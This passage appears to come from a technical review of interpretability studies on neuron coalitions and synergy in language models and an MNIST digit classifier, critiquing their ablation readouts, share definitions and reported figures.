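The definitions, which count a share above 70% as high and one below 10% as low, make some of these outcomes more likely than others. If a coalition's output spreads evenly over 500 coalitions in the next layer, each receives 0.2%, so the coalition counts as vanished even though all 500 use its output. Mergers are hard to detect because the shares involved are too large. If two equal coalitions combine into one, each supplies half of its input, far above the 10% limit. The categories leave out shares between 10% and 70%, yet the percentages in every row add up to 100, so the intermediate cases must have been assigned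 by some other rule.

The percentages have two further problems. The influence formula uses the activations of the source neurons in the preprint and those of the residual stream's coordinates in the published paper, but every percentage is the same in both versions. Also, all 84 percentages for Pythia lie within one point of the midpoint between Mistral's and LLaMA's, although those two models differ by as much as 31 points. Separate measurements of a third model would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, and the paper contains no explanation for it. Until it is explained, the Pythia figures should not count as independent support.

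Features in the residual stream, by contrast, seem to persist across layers. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which most of these features changed little from layer to layer. Laptev and colleagues traced features found by sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2 2B by matching each one to the most similar direction in the layer before. After layer 18 of 26, fewer new features appeared and most came from earlier layers. To test the matches, they removed the earlier feature and checked whether the later one switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the top five.

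The two results are compatible, because a signal that a coalition in layer 7 writes to the residual stream can stay there until layer 12 reads it. Laptev and colleagues would count this as a persisting feature, while Chowdhury and colleagues, who look only at the next layer, would count the coalition as vanished.

### Coalitions in a digit classifier

The ICLR version adds an experiment on MNIST digits, with better controls than the language-model tests. The network converts each image into 256 numbers, passes them through four gated MLP blocks, and classifies the image with 98.8% accuracy. The 256 numbers, which Chowdhury and colleagues call neurons, are coordinates of the residual stream. The experimenters grouped these coordinates separately at each layer and kept group sizes similar across all five methods. The table averages over three middle layers. Digit purity is the share of the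 most common digit among the 128 images that activate a group most strongly.

| Grouping | Average size | Accuracy drop (points) | Pairwise synergy | Synergy ratio | Digit purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.9 | 0.18 | 0.010 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| K-means | 8.1 | 0.29 | 0.018 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Hierarchical | 8.0 | 0.33 | 0.021 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Hedonic, co-activation | 8.2 | 0.57 | 0.036 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
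| Hedonic, ablation synergy | 8.3 | 0.91 | 0.052 | 0.29 | 0.86 |

These synergy scores are more consistent than those for the language models. Putting the averages into the ratio formula gives a similar average single drop for every method, about 1.1 to 1.3, as expected when all the methods group the same units.

Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the analysis on a network with random weights and on one trained with shuffled labels. In the third layer, the purity of the hedonic coalitions fell from 0.88 to 0.20 with random weights and 0.23 with shuffled labels, and their synergy ratio fell from 0.31 to 0.05 and 0.06. The algorithm therefore does not produce digit-specific groups from every network. The low ratios also suggest that selecting pairs with high estimates does not by itself explain the scores in the trained network.

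A third measure compared each coalition's most activating images with simple shapes, such as a horizontal bar at the top or a loop in the centre. Alignment with the best-matching shape was 0.42 in the trained network, 0.17 with random weights and 0.19 with shuffled labels. One of the coalitions shown responds to the loop in 0 and 8, another to the top bar in 3 and 7, and a third to a curve in 3, 5 and 6. These examples may not be typical, because a coalition whose top images were half 0s and half 8s would have a purity of only 0.5, far below the average.

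### Two readouts in one experiment

The MNIST experiment uses one readout for single units and another for synergy. To score a single unit, the experimenters ablate it, pass the result through the remaining blocks and the classifier, and measure the change in loss. They call this "a local first-order approximation" of the unit's contribution. It is first-order in that it removes one unit at a time, but it is not local, because it includes how later layers respond. To score synergy, they use the layer-local logit.

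| Units ablated | Read at the hidden layer | Read at the output |
|---|---|---|
| One | Used to calculate the synergy ratio | Defined, but no results reported |
| Two | Pairwise synergy | Not measured |
| A whole coalition | Not measured | Accuracy drop |

If ablating a single unit changes the loss but not the layer-local logit, later layers turn the unit's signal into something useful. If ablating it changes the logit but not the loss, later layers ignore the signal, erase it or make up for its absence. Similarly, an interaction between two units that appears only at the output arises in later layers, and one that appears only at the hidden layer either comes from the layer-local readout or is cancelled later.

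Comparing single-unit loss with pairwise synergy at the layer supports neither conclusion, because the two measurements differ in both the readout and the number of units. A unit could have no effect on the loss and still score high on synergy because it has a backup, because the copied head is misleading, or because it matters only in combination with other units. The experimenters would need to measure pairs at the output to distinguish these explanations.

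The accuracy drops give some indirect evidence about interactions at the output. Every method divides the same 256 units into groups, so the single-unit drops add up to the same total for each method. If the units' effects on accuracy were additive, the group drops would also add up to that total, and groups of the same size would have the same average drop under every method. The table shows how interactions change this, using four inputs that all start on and two ways of pairing them.

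| Output | Average drop, pairs {A,B} and {C,D} | Average drop, pairs {A,C} and {B,D} |
|---|---|---|
| (A AND B) + (C AND D) | 1 | 2 |
| (A OR B) + (C OR D) | 1 | 0 |
| A + B + C + D | 2 | 2 |

Grouping synergistic units together lowers the average drop, and grouping redundant units together raises it. In the MNIST network, the drops for the roughly 31 hedonic coalitions in a layer total about 28 points, compared with about 6 for 32 random groups. The hedonic coalitions are therefore more redundant than random groups at the output, even though they look more synergistic by the hidden-layer score. The same argument would apply to the language models if their reported drops are averages over all coalitions.

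The name movers and their backups in the two-name circuit show the same kind of redundancy, but a random set of the same size was roughly additive in *Conditional Co-Ablation*.

For the digit coalitions, the redundancy may come from using accuracy as the score. If eight units each add a little to the logit for 7, losing one rarely changes the network's answer, but losing all eight often does, even when their effects on the logit are additive. The high digit purity of the coalitions fits this explanation. If it is correct, the hedonic game finds units that support the same answer, which is useful but different from finding units that work only in combination.

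### Synergy as a gain in interpretability

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, use "synergy" for something else again: whether adding two neurons' activations gives a signal that is easier to interpret than either neuron. They first define an interpretability index, II, as the average similarity between the five images that activate a neuron most strongly. A neuron that responds only to cats scores higher than one that responds to both cats and cars. The synergy of neurons a and b is then

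synergy(a,b) = II(a + b) − max[II(a), II(b)],

after rescaling the activations to a common mean and spread. The index relies on a separate image network to judge similarity. In the early layers of a ResNet50, that network's choices agreed moderately well with those of human participants.

Klindt and colleagues calculated synergy for every pair of neurons in an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. Many pairs had negative synergy, meaning that adding the neurons made the result harder to interpret, but a good fraction had positive synergy. Pairs with correlated activations had slightly higher synergy on average, although some uncorrelated pairs also gave very interpretable sums. The neurons that were already easiest to interpret gained the least. The same patterns appeared in recordings from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys.

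Measuring interpretability synergy involves no ablation and doesn't show how the network uses the neurons. If one neuron responds to cats and cars and another to cats and horses, their sum responds most strongly to cats, so they have positive interpretability synergy. But both carry information about cats, so they might be redundant in a network that detects cats. Conversely, a later neuron might recognise cars by combining a wheel detector and a window detector in an AND gate. The two detectors are functionally synergistic, but each is already easy to interpret, and the images that most activate their sum could be a mixture of wheels and windows.

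The formula subtracts the score of the better neuron, but the coalition experiments make no such comparison. A digit purity of 0.86 could mean that eight units together identify a digit that none of them identifies alone, or that one unit already identifies it and the other seven add little. Subtracting the purity of each coalition's best unit would distinguish these cases.
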